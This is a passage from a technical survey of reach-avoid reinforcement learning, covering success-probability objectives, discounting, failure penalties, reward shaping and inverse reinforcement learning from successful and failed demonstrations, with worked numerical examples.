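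With no deadline, the reach-avoid probability can also be written exactly as an average reward. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, assume that the system can never leave the target set or the avoid set once it enters, and give a reward of 1 for every step in the target set. The average reward per step over an endless run then equals the reach-avoid probability, because a finite delay before reaching the target does not affect the average.

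Omidi and colleagues also show the effect of adding a separate limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a robot can either wait or make an attempt that eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and fails with probability 0.1, and the limit on failure is 0.09. Any fixed rule that sometimes attempts the task will eventually complete the attempt, so it fails with probability 0.1 and breaks the limit. The only permitted fixed rule is to wait forever. But the robot can instead choose at random at the start, committing to the attempt with probability 0.9 and to waiting otherwise. It then fails with probability 0.09 and succeeds with probability 0.81. This is optimal for the problem as stated, but once the robot has committed to the attempt, its risk of failure is 0.1, which is above the limit.

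### Learning the probability from samples

When nobody knows the transition probabilities, a learner can estimate the success probability of a given policy from observed moves. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, do this with temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards a target computed from the next state:

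$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big(y - V(s)\big), \qquad y = \begin{cases} 0 & s \in \mathcal{F},\\ 1 & s \in \mathcal{T},\\ V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The method needs only a way to check whether a state belongs to each set. A run that reaches the simulation's time limit doesn't count as a failure, because the target for its last recorded move is still the estimate for the next state. Fontanari and colleagues assume that every run would eventually end in one of the two sets, which makes the solution unique. A policy that can freeze violates this assumption.

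Training needs a signal from both success and failure. Fontanari and colleagues trained the network on a simulated hopping robot with falls as the only outcome. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of tested states from which the robot stayed upright at least 99% of the time. Without a target set, no state provides a value of 1, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere fits all the training targets.

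### Why margins answer a different question

When outcomes are random, a margin-based value doesn't measure the probability of success. One way to extend the margin payoff to random outcomes is to average it, but the sign of the average can mislead because it also depends on how narrowly runs succeed and how badly they fail. Suppose 90% of runs succeed with a payoff of −0.1 and 10% fail with a payoff of 1. The average is 0.01, and a positive value indicates failure. If 60% of runs succeed with a payoff of −1 and 40% fail with a payoff of 1, the average is −0.2, which indicates success even though success is less likely than in the first case.

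The more common approach assumes the worst outcome at each step. In the three-cell example, the worst outcome of moving fast is the pit, and the worst outcome of moving carefully is staying put forever. The worst-case analysis therefore rejects the starting state, although the careful robot succeeds with probability 1. This analysis is right against an opponent or when any possible failure is unacceptable, but it ignores how likely each outcome is.

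Fontanari and colleagues show the difference on a one-variable system with bell-shaped noise that can be up to four times as strong as the control. The system can never reach the target from outside if the noise always takes its worst value, but it succeeds with high probability from a large region when the noise is random.

They also compared their estimates with the worst-case method of Li, Lee and colleagues on the drone race and the hopping robot, using 4,000 simulated runs from each test state to establish the true probability of success. A state counted as successful if that probability was at least 0.99. At the standard thresholds in the drone race, the probability estimate wrongly approved far fewer states than the worst-case method did. A true worst-case method should approve almost no state that fails under ordinary noise, so its network had evidently not found the worst disturbances.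 Fontanari and colleagues suspect the same for the hopping robot. The better estimates took about 8.5 hours of computation on the hopping robot, compared with 6 minutes for the worst-case method.

### How discounting can favour the risky action

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor below 1. A success after $T$ steps is then worth $\gamma^T$, so the expected return mixes the probability of success with its speed. In the three-cell example, the returns from the start are

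$$V_{\text{fast}} = (0.9\gamma)^3, \qquad V_{\text{careful}} = \left(\frac{0.5\gamma}{1-0.5\gamma}\right)^3.$$

| Discount factor | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.741 |
| 8/9 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| 0.8 | 0.373 | 0.296 |

When $\gamma$ is below 8/9, the risky action has the higher value. If we read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the episode ends at each step, that chance is 20% at $\gamma = 0.8$, twice the risk of falling into the pit, so hurrying makes sense. The threshold depends on how slowly the careful action makes progress. If a careful move advanced the robot only one time in twenty, the risky action would have the higher value whenever $\gamma$ was below about 0.994.

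*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities is certain to preserve the best policy for reaching a goal, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The proof uses a choice like the one between fast and careful. One action usually reaches the goal at once but sometimes fails permanently, while the other is certain to reach it after a wait that can be made as long as necessary. An average reward of the kind Omidi and colleagues use avoids this problem.

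Discounting can still be useful in a particular environment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that the best discounted value for reaching a state approaches the best undiscounted probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With finitely many states and actions, there is therefore a discount factor below 1 for which maximizing discounted value also maximizes the probability of reaching the state. But the engineer has to choose the discount factor before knowing how long the safe route takes.

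Another remedy is to correct the discounted return for the delay. The return is a lower bound on the success probability, but *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* notes that the bound can be very loose for long tasks. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps has a discounted return of only 0.13. The paper's method estimates the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs and divides the return by it. In the three-cell example at $\gamma = 0.8$, this average is 0.512 for the fast robot and 0.296 for the careful one, so the division recovers their success probabilities, 0.729 and 1, exactly. With learned estimates, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, and the correction can't be learned until some runs succeed.

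### Choosing a penalty for failure

Engineers often subtract a penalty $\kappa$ when the agent fails. Without discounting, the expected return becomes the probability of success minus $\kappa$ times the probability of failure. If every run must end in success or failure, this equals $(1+\kappa)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{success}) - \kappa$, and the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. It matters when the agent can avoid finishing, when the return is discounted, or when individual steps have negative rewards.

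Suppose the robot is one cell from the goal and $\gamma = 0.8$. Moving carefully until it arrives is worth 2/3. Moving fast is worth

$$0.8\,(0.9 - 0.1\kappa) = 0.72 - 0.08\kappa,$$

so a pit penalty above 2/3 makes caution the better choice. Further from the goal, a smaller penalty is enough, because the reward the robot is hurrying towards is already more heavily discounted. With a penalty of 0.5, the best policy is to move carefully through the first two cells and then rush the last one, which gives a 10% chance of falling into the pit.

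Too large a penalty can cause the freezing that Zhang and colleagues warn about. If the robot can only move fast or wait, waiting forever has a return of 0, so one cell from the goal, waiting is better than moving once the penalty exceeds 9.

When each step carries a penalty, the best policy can be to fail early. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 per step and the goal is two steps away, but an unsafe state that ends the episode is only one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy is to enter it immediately. That penalty must exceed 2 for reaching the goal to be the better choice.

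Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough for every reward function within a given range:

$$\kappa > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

$D$ is the longest expected time any policy takes to finish. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across states, in the probability of ending safely, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Their theorem's further claim that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task reward, can't be right. In the undiscounted three-cell example, $D$ is 6 and $C$ is 0.081, so the formula gives a penalty of about 74, but the careful policy is optimal even with no penalty.

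Computing $D$ and $C$ requires knowledge of every policy, so in practice the agent sets the penalty to the gap between its lowest and highest value estimates and updates it during training. Training took longer with larger penalties in a small grid with a lava cell, where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's actions.

The delay between a mistake and its consequence also matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a deterministic system that receives $-C$ (here a penalty) at every step after it becomes unsafe. Suppose an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. In the worst case, the agent collects the highest reward $r_{\max}$ until then, while a safe agent collects only the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions always rank higher if

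$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty per step must exceed about 0.11 if the crash comes within 10 steps and about 6.5 if it can take 200. A fast vehicle that can no longer brake in time therefore needs a larger penalty than a slow one that stops almost at once.

### Summed costs against the reach-avoid objective

Hsu and colleagues compared a summed cost with their margin-based objective on a point that moves steadily upwards and can only steer left or right. The point must reach a target box without touching any of three obstacles or leaving the area. The summed cost was −1 for a step into the target, 0.1 or 1 for a step into the failure set, and 0 otherwise. They trained each version 50 times and measured the share of 1,281 starting positions from which the point succeeded.

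The summed cost gave a reasonable set of winning positions only with a penalty of 1, and even then the paths often passed close to the obstacles. The reach-avoid objective eventually achieved a higher success rate than the summed cost with a penalty of 1, and it learned much faster than the summed cost with a penalty of 0.1. A collision didn't end the run in these tests, so with a penalty of 0.1, the plan with the lowest summed cost could be to drive through an obstacle and collect the reward behind it, even though this counts as a failure.

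Hsu and colleagues then replaced the obstacles with two thin ones. The summed cost produced correct behaviour only near the target. Ending the episode at a collision helped, especially at the sides, but the point still hit the obstacles when it started in the central region below them. The reach-avoid policy was correct almost everywhere. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the obstacles that the penalty does not spread easily to the positions below. When collisions didn't end the episode, crossing a thin obstacle could also have added little to the summed cost, because the point was penalised only for the few steps it spent inside.

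The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective because the two versions also differed in other ways. The summed version used a discount factor of 0.95, so a target 50 steps away was worth only 0.08, while the reach-avoid version used 0.9999. The reach-avoid learner also received distances to the target and obstacles at every step, while the summed-cost learner received nothing until it touched one of them. The results do show that a summed cost needs careful tuning.

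### Sparse rewards and shaping

A terminal reward is sparse, meaning that the reward is 0 at almost every step. If a learner's value estimates start at 0, they stay there until a run succeeds, so they don't distinguish between actions. After the first success, the information spreads backwards from the target, by one step per update in the simplest temporal-difference method. Hoshino and Nakahira describe a related difficulty when a network is trained only to satisfy the differential equation for the success probability. A constant satisfies the equation everywhere except at the edges of the two sets, so training can produce a nearly constant answer. They train the network on sampled runs first and introduce the equation gradually.

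Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of sparsity on simulated robot arms. The arm starts in a random pose and has five seconds, or 125 steps, to bring its tip to a target of 1 centimetre anywhere in its workspace. A random policy hits the target in about 0.006% of episodes, so the first reward takes about 2 million steps on average. Weihing and Eivazi compared three rewards, with $d$ as the distance from the tip to the target:

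- The sparse reward pays 1 for each step at the target and 0 otherwise.
- The semi-sparse reward adds a term that rises linearly as $d$ falls.
- The dense reward is proportional to $e^{-20d}$, with $d$ in metres, and has no bonus for reaching the target.

The sparse reward failed completely. The other two worked, and agents learned faster and positioned the tip more precisely with the dense reward. The best agents reached the target without a collision in 96.1% of episodes on one arm and 98.8% on the other. Weihing and Eivazi note that earlier research favoured sparse rewards, but accidental successes are much more common with a smaller workspace or a larger target.

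For the reach-avoid version, they added a spherical obstacle and a penalty that grows as any part of the arm approaches it. With the semi-sparse reward, the arm learned slightly more slowly but had 1.5% fewer collisions with itself and 1% fewer with the obstacle. One possible reason is that the semi-sparse reward is substantial at every step, even far from the target, so a collision always means losing some reward. By contrast, the dense reward is almost 0 half a metre from the target.

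On the first arm, the best reach-avoid agent succeeded in 86.8% of episodes and hit the obstacle in 4.8%. An agent trained with no obstacle succeeded in 86.6% and hit it in 10.3%. Training with the penalty therefore halved the collisions but barely raised the success rate. About 6% of the reach-avoid agent's episodes ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. In a second comparison in the same benchmark, success rose more, from 75.8% to 82.6%.

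Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping. The safest form, potential-based shaping, uses the policy-preserving term $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ from the discussion of ambiguous rewards. With $\Phi$ as the negative distance to the goal, the agent learns from every step whether it is getting closer. For an episode that ends at step $T$, the added terms sum to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

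so $\Phi$ must be 0 at every state that ends the episode, including failures. This can look wrong, because a robot that falls into a pit three cells from the goal then receives a bonus of 3. But a robot that reaches the goal from the same place collects the same total in smaller pieces. If the pit keeps a potential of −3 instead, shaping adds a hidden penalty for falling.

Potential-based shaping only addresses slow learning. In the three-cell example at $\gamma = 0.8$, the shaped reward still favours moving fast because it preserves the discounted objective. Shaping also doesn't help when the potential is poor. A potential based on straight-line distance, for example, rewards an agent for approaching a wall between it and the goal, so the agent has to learn the detour despite the shaping signal.

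Other dense rewards can change which behaviour is best. The robot arm's dense reward is 1 at the centre of the target and still 0.67 at a distance of 2 centimetres, so an arm that hovers just outside the target loses relatively little. The semi-sparse reward subtracts the distance from twice the arm's reach, which keeps it positive in almost all cases. Without that offset, every step would give a negative reward until the arm reached the target, and ending the episode early could give a higher return. When Weihing and Eivazi added a large penalty for acceleration, the arm learned to end the episode by colliding immediately, which avoided further penalties. A much smaller penalty reduced acceleration by up to 12% without harming the final performance, though it slowed early learning.

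It is also possible to make the success signal denser inside the recursion. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* replaces the discounted recursion based on 0 and 1 with a margin-based one, in which the target margin can vary outside the target set. The expectation over next states stays inside the recursion, and the failure margin takes only two values, so the result still gives a lower bound on the success probability. With the same correction for delay and the same number of training iterations, the share of runs that reached the target rose in all four simulated tasks:

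| Task | Recursion with 0 and 1 | Recursion with margins |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopping robot | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Point robot | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% |

These agents were also minimising a running cost, which can favour standing still when the success signal is weak, so the gains may be smaller when success is the only objective. Unlike the terminal reward, the denser signal requires a useful measure of progress, which someone has to supply or learn from the labelled runs.

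## Inferring a reward from both kinds of demonstration

A learner can build a dense reward from labelled runs if someone first chooses a list of features. A feature $\phi_k(s,a)$ is a number describing a state and action, such as 1 when the robot is right beside a bystander and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

$$r(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a),$$

and the demonstrations determine the weights.

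### Matching the successful runs

The feature expectation $\mu_\pi$ of a policy is the average total of each feature along its runs, and $\tilde\mu_D$ is the same average over the successful demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why a learner should make the two equal. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w$, the expected return of a policy is $w \cdot \mu_\pi$. A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore earns the expert's return, even though the weights are unknown.

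Many policies can match the same averages. Maximum causal entropy inference picks the one whose actions are most random, because any other choice would assume something that the data doesn't show. It maximises

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_\pi = \tilde\mu_D.$$

The standard way to solve such a problem attaches a multiplier to each matching condition, and these multipliers act as the reward weights $w$. For given weights, the best policy comes from a soft Bellman backup, which works backwards from the last step:

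$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

An ordinary backup would take the maximum over actions. The logarithm of summed exponentials is close to the maximum when one action is much better than the rest, but it leaves every action some probability. The learner then compares the policy's averages with the expert's and takes a gradient step:

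$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\tilde\mu_D - \mu_\pi).$$

A feature's weight goes up if the expert's runs contain more of that feature than the policy's runs do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between two coupled steps in this way. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient step also increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. Under this interpretation, a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features, but the feature-matching argument then no longer applies.

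Suppose a robot makes a single choice between a path to the goal and a path into a pit, and the two features record which one it took. It chooses the goal with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{goal}}-w_{\text{pit}})}}.$$

If 80% of the demonstrations reach the goal, the weights stop changing once they differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If all of them reach it, no finite difference is large enough, and the weights keep growing as long as training continues.

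The causal version matters when outcomes are random. An older version, maximum entropy inference, applies the same idea to whole trajectories, and Gleave and Toyer warn that this favours risky behaviour. Suppose a shortcut returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, while a safe route always returns 8. The older model weights each trajectory by its chance of occurring times $e$ to the power of its return, so it predicts that about 79% of runs take the shortcut, as though the agent could choose the outcome. The causal version uses the shortcut's expected return of 0 and predicts that about one run in 3,000 takes it. The older version is still used, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, and it does no harm when the outcome of each action is certain.

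### Adding the failed runs

Shiarlis and colleagues keep the matching condition and add a second aim, which is that the policy's feature expectations should differ from those of the failed runs. Let $\mu^D_\pi$ and $\mu^F_\pi$ be the policy's feature expectations when it starts where the successful and failed runs started, and let $\tilde\mu_F$ be the average over the failed runs. The problem is

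$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\ H(\pi) + \theta\cdot z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu^D_\pi = \tilde\mu_D, \quad \mu^F_\pi - \tilde\mu_F = z.$$

Here $z$ is the difference from the failures, $\theta$ weights the difference in each feature, and the last term stops $\theta$ from growing without limit. A larger $\lambda$ gives the failures less influence. Shiarlis and colleagues also considered requiring each difference to exceed a threshold, but that condition isn't linear and was hard to handle.

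The two conditions have multipliers $w_D$ and $w_F$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\theta$ and $z$ to zero gives $\theta = w_F$ and $z = \lambda w_F$, so

$$w_F = \frac{\mu^F_\pi - \tilde\mu_F}{\lambda}.$$

(One intermediate line of the published derivation omits the $\theta \cdot z$ term, but the final update is right.) Each iteration of the algorithm has five steps:

1. Plan with the soft backup, using the reward $(w_D + w_F)\cdot\phi$.
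2. Compute the policy's feature expectations from both sets of starting states.
3. Move $w_D$ a small step towards matching the successes.
4. Set $w_F$ from the formula above.
5. Multiply $\lambda$ by a factor below 1, unless it has reached a chosen floor.

In the one-choice example, suppose the current policy has feature expectations of (0.6, 0.4) for goal and pit, and every failed run ended in the pit, so the failures' feature expectations are (0, 1). With $\lambda = 1$, the update gives $w_F = (0.6, -0.6)$. If $w_F$ was zero before the update and we ignore the small change in $w_D$, the probability of choosing the goal rises from 0.6 to 0.83. With $\lambda = 10$, $w_F$ is only (0.06, −0.06), and the probability rises to 0.63.

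The formula can also handle runs that failed in just one respect. Suppose the failed runs all reached the target but hit someone on the way, so their averages for arrivals and collisions are (1, 1). Suppose also that the current policy's averages are (0.9, 0.3). With $\lambda = 1$, the failure weights are (−0.1, −0.7). The penalty for arriving is small and shrinks to zero as the policy's arrival rate approaches 1.

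However, the formula rewards any difference from the failures, in either direction. Suppose half of the failed runs fell into the pit and the other half ran out of time, so their average for the pit is 0.5. An early policy that falls in 70% of the time gets a positive failure weight of $0.2/\lambda$ on the pit, which encourages it to fall in more often. The successes counteract this through $w_D$. Starting with a large $\lambda$ helps because the policy can learn from the successes to avoid the pit before the failures have much influence.

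The matching condition also limits what failures can contribute. If both kinds of run start from the same distribution of states, then $\mu^F_\pi$ equals $\mu^D_\pi$ for every policy, and matching fixes both at $\tilde\mu_D$. The difference from the failures is then constant. If the updates converge, $w_D$ offsets $w_F$, and the policy is the same as one learned from the successes alone. Failures can change the final policy only if they start from a different distribution of states or use separate features. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that their method permits separate features for the failures, but leave this to future work.

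### Why the weights can oscillate

For a given difference $z$, the best $\theta$ is $z/\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\big\|\mu^F_\pi - \tilde\mu_F\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu^D_\pi = \tilde\mu_D.$$

The entropy is concave in the frequencies with which the policy visits states and actions, so it has a single peak that local search can find. The squared distance is convex, so it increases faster the further the policy moves from the failures. When $\lambda$ is small, the total objective is no longer concave, and the usual guarantees for Lagrange multiplier methods don't apply.

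The one-choice example shows where this starts to matter. When the policy chooses the goal with probability $p$ and all failures ended in the pit, the objective is $H(p) + p^2/\lambda$. The entropy has a second derivative of $-1/(p(1-p))$ and the failure term has one of $2/\lambda$, so the total is concave at $p$ only if

$$\lambda > 2p(1-p).$$

The algorithm becomes unstable below the same threshold, which is 0.32 if 80% of the successful agent's runs reach the goal. Above the threshold, repeated updates with a small step size shrink a small error in the policy. Below it, they enlarge the error. Each move away from the failures increases $w_F$, which pushes the policy further away, while $w_D$ pulls it back only gradually.

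Shiarlis and colleagues also attribute the oscillation to the two kinds of update, since a small change in $w_D$ can accompany a large jump in $w_F$. They address this by annealing $\lambda$, starting with a large value and lowering it in stages. The lowering has to stop at a minimum value, because the instability would return if $\lambda$ kept falling.

### What the experiments tested

The first tests used a simulated grid with a robot, a target and a moving obstacle. Twenty binary features recorded the robot's displacement from the target and the obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward for a successful agent and another for a failing agent, and generated demonstrations from the maximum-entropy policy for each. They scored the learned policy under both rewards from new starting states. A good policy has a high value under the successful agent's reward ("success value") and a low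 value under the failing agent's reward ("failure value"). The baseline was maximum causal entropy inference from the successful demonstrations alone.

| Scenario | Successful agent's aim | Failing agent's aim | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle | Higher success value, similar failure value |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Reach the target, hit the obstacle | Higher success value, but arriving also adds to the failure value |
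| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle | Higher success value, lower failure value |

In the complementary scenario, the successful agent had no reason to avoid the obstacle, so only the failed demonstrations showed that hitting it was bad. The learned policy had a lower failure value than even the successful demonstrations. Annealing made learning more stable in all three scenarios, though it slowed learning in the contrasting and complementary ones.

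These gains are hard to reconcile with exact feature matching. The simulated tests appear to have used the same five training starts for both kinds of demonstration, in which case the failures should not have changed the final policy. The advantage after 60 iterations would then have to come from weights that hadn't yet settled. That advantage can still be useful, since practical training also stops at some point, but it depends on when training stops. A further test in the contrasting scenario avoids this problem because it kept five starts for the failures and used up to 2,000 for the successes. The method still outperformed the baseline.

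The second domain, Factory, is a planning benchmark with 512 states and 10 actions in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts. The successful agent received its largest reward, 0.4, for joining the parts. The failing agent received 1 for cleaning the first part and 0.4 for painting it, but lost 2 for joining the parts. Both agents were rewarded for some of the same work. The learned policy had a higher success value and a lower failure value than the baseline. Its success value was close to that of the policy behind the successful demonstrations.

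Because the true reward for the telepresence robot was unknown, Shiarlis and colleagues applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning separately to the 47 expert runs and the 59 simulated failures, using 1,401 binary features. They treated the two inferred rewards as the true rewards, generated new demonstrations from them, and compared the methods on these demonstrations. Over six runs, adding failures substantially improved the success value and left the failure value about the same. Without annealing, the method oscillated before converging.

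This was an easier test than learning directly from the recorded runs, because the "true" reward was defined as a weighted sum of the same features and the demonstrators behaved exactly as the inference method assumes. The failures in all three domains came from an agent pursuing its own reward, which is not how accidental failures arise. Feature totals also discard the order of events. Li and colleagues say the method doesn't fully analyse failure patterns, and their own method takes into account when each state occurs.

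### Learning from accidental failures

In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) collected demonstrations from people who were trying to succeed. Participants used virtual-reality controllers to guide a simulated gripper towards a cuboid or a mug, and a physics engine determined whether the grasp was stable. Of 120 attempts with each object, 33 failed with the cuboid and 44 with the mug. The failed attempts often differed from the successful ones only in the last few steps.

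Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over rewards, and a reward becomes more probable if the demonstrated actions have high values under it. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature total after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $a$ is the best action there, then for every alternative $a'$

$$w\cdot\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')\big) \ge 0.$$

Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one half, called a half-space. The vector in brackets points towards the half that remains. Xie and colleagues collect these vectors for the demonstrated actions, and again for the actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. They measure how similar the two collections are, from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The difference

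$$\Delta U = \text{sim}(\text{successes}, \text{policy}) - \text{sim}(\text{failures}, \text{policy})$$

is high when the policy would act like the successful demonstrators and unlike the failed ones. It enters the probability of the weights:

$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum Q(s,a) + \beta\,\Delta U\Big).$$

The algorithm samples randomly from this distribution. It proposes a small change to the weights, computes a new policy if the old one no longer looks optimal, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how probable the new weights are relative to the old ones. A neural network learns the features at the same time.

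The sum of $Q$ values covers failed demonstrations as well as successful ones, so the method treats the actions in the failed ones as evidence of good behaviour, except where $\Delta U$ indicates otherwise. This assumption suits a grasp that goes wrong at the end, but it would be strange for demonstrations in which someone deliberately drives a robot into people.

Early in training, $\Delta U$ fluctuates around zero and can bias the weights. Xie and colleagues therefore tried a variant that adds $\beta_2|\Delta U|$ to the exponent and gradually lowers $\beta_2$ from 1,000 to 100, the value of $\beta$. At the start, a $\Delta U$ of −0.1 adds 90 to the exponent and a $\Delta U$ of 0 adds nothing, so the variant gives a higher exponent to a policy that resembles the failures than to one that is neutral between successes and failures. By the end, a negative $\Delta U$ has no effect because the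 two terms cancel.

The variant still did slightly better in most tests. With two successes for every failure, the errors were:

| Method | Cuboid | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, with the extra term | 0.72% | 2.44% |
| Half-spaces | 0.78% | 3.12% |
| Semi-supervised method that also uses failures | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Maximum entropy, successes only | 3.99% | 5.77% |

The semi-supervised method is the fairer comparison, since the maximum-entropy method received only the successful two thirds of the data. The errors measure how closely the learned agent's rewards followed those of successful human attempts, not how many grasps held. Xie and colleagues also built the reference reward from the successful attempts. The reward is 0.02 in the region spanned by those attempts' final states, 0.01 in the region spanned by their earlier states, and −0.01 elsewhere. A gripper that stops just short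 of a stable grasp could still be in the highest-reward region.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling how demonstrators make mistakes. They start from all the rewards that are consistent with the data, known as the feasible reward set. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on each state and action, so that $r\cdot d_k$ is the average reward. The feasible set is

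$$\mathcal{R} = \Big\{\, r \;:\; \max_d\, r\cdot d - r\cdot d_k \le \varepsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \,\Big\}.$$

Kim and colleagues write these conditions as linear constraints, which standard software can solve when the problem is small. Each new demonstrator adds constraints, so the set can shrink but never grow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already shown that imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set when an optimal one is present. Kim and colleagues prove that an optimal demonstrator isn't necessary if the imperfect ones together cover enough of the task.

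Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to handle only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the expert's shortfall from the best behaviour under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inference it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method fits the pooled behaviour, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing. The pattern was similar when they trained a language model to do arithmetic from the examples of five demonstrators, who could each use one of five tools. The learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 70% of comparisons on average, against 32% for maximum-entropy inference.

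A failed run doesn't fit easily into this scheme. A bound loose enough to allow for a failed run excludes few rewards. A failure label instead suggests a lower bound, namely that the run fell short by at least some amount. But the shortfall is a convex function of the reward, so the rewards that exceed a lower bound don't generally form a convex set, and a linear program can't search them directly. Shiarlis and colleagues' squared distance causes trouble for a similar reason. A comparison between the two kinds of run is easier to include, because

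$$r\cdot(d_{\text{success}} - d_{\text{failure}}) \ge \delta$$

is linear in $r$. Kim and colleagues allow constraints of this form when someone knows the gap in performance.

Kim and colleagues also need a rule for choosing one reward from the set, since uninformative constant rewards are always feasible. They choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be worse. Failed runs could supply this baseline, but the experiments don't test that. Someone also has to provide the bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data.

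### Can a weighted sum express "never enter"?

A weighted sum of features can't penalise the failure set unless some feature identifies it. Even then, the feature averages can hide whether the runs that reached the goal also avoided failure. Suppose the features record whether a run reached the goal and whether it hit someone. In one set of 100 runs, 50 reach the goal without hitting anyone, and the other 50 hit someone and never reach it. In another set, 50 runs hit someone and then reach the goal, and the other 50 do neither. Both sets have averages of (0.5, 0.5), so they get the same score under any weights, although half the runs in the first set succeed and none in the second do. Ending each run at a collision fixes this, as does recording past collisions in the state and counting only collision-free arrivals.

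With that fixed, a finite penalty can be enough if actions have deterministic outcomes, as the per-step threshold in the previous section showed. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty for failure, and any larger one, makes the optimal controllers safe wherever safety is possible, without making them worse at the original task. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and a very large one is safe in theory but can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems.

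*CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite coefficient to enforce a constraint exactly. A quadratic penalty, for example, is almost flat near zero, so it barely penalizes a tiny violation. Massiani and colleagues' penalty rises in proportion to the discounted risk of failure, even when that risk is small, so the two findings are consistent.

When chance affects the outcome, an agent with a fixed penalty for failure will accept a small enough risk in exchange for more reward. With a penalty of 100, it will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision to gain 0.2, because the expected penalty is only 0.1. Raising the penalty to 1,000 rules out that risk, but not one a tenth as large. In a known problem with finitely many states and actions, some penalty is large enough to rule out all risk whenever a risk-free policy exists. But no single penalty is large enough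 for every problem, and people usually want to use a learned reward in places that the demonstrations didn't cover.

The inference methods also stop when the averages match, even if the penalty for failure is still too small to prevent it. In the one-choice example, demonstrators reached the goal 80% of the time, so the inferred reward was 1.39 higher for the goal than for the pit. If the safe path in a new building loses 2 more units of reward on other features, the best action under that reward is to enter the pit. In Shiarlis and colleagues' method, the failures can contribute a penalty of at most $1/\lambda$ for a feature whose total lies between 0 and 1. Lowering $\lambda$ raises this limit but risks bringing back the oscillation.

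The soft policy adds a further risk because it gives every action a positive probability. If entering the pit is worth 10 less than the alternative, the policy still enters it about once in 22,000 choices, or in about 0.5% of runs with 100 such choices. A robot can avoid this by always taking the best action under the learned reward, but its safety then depends entirely on whether the learned penalty is large enough.

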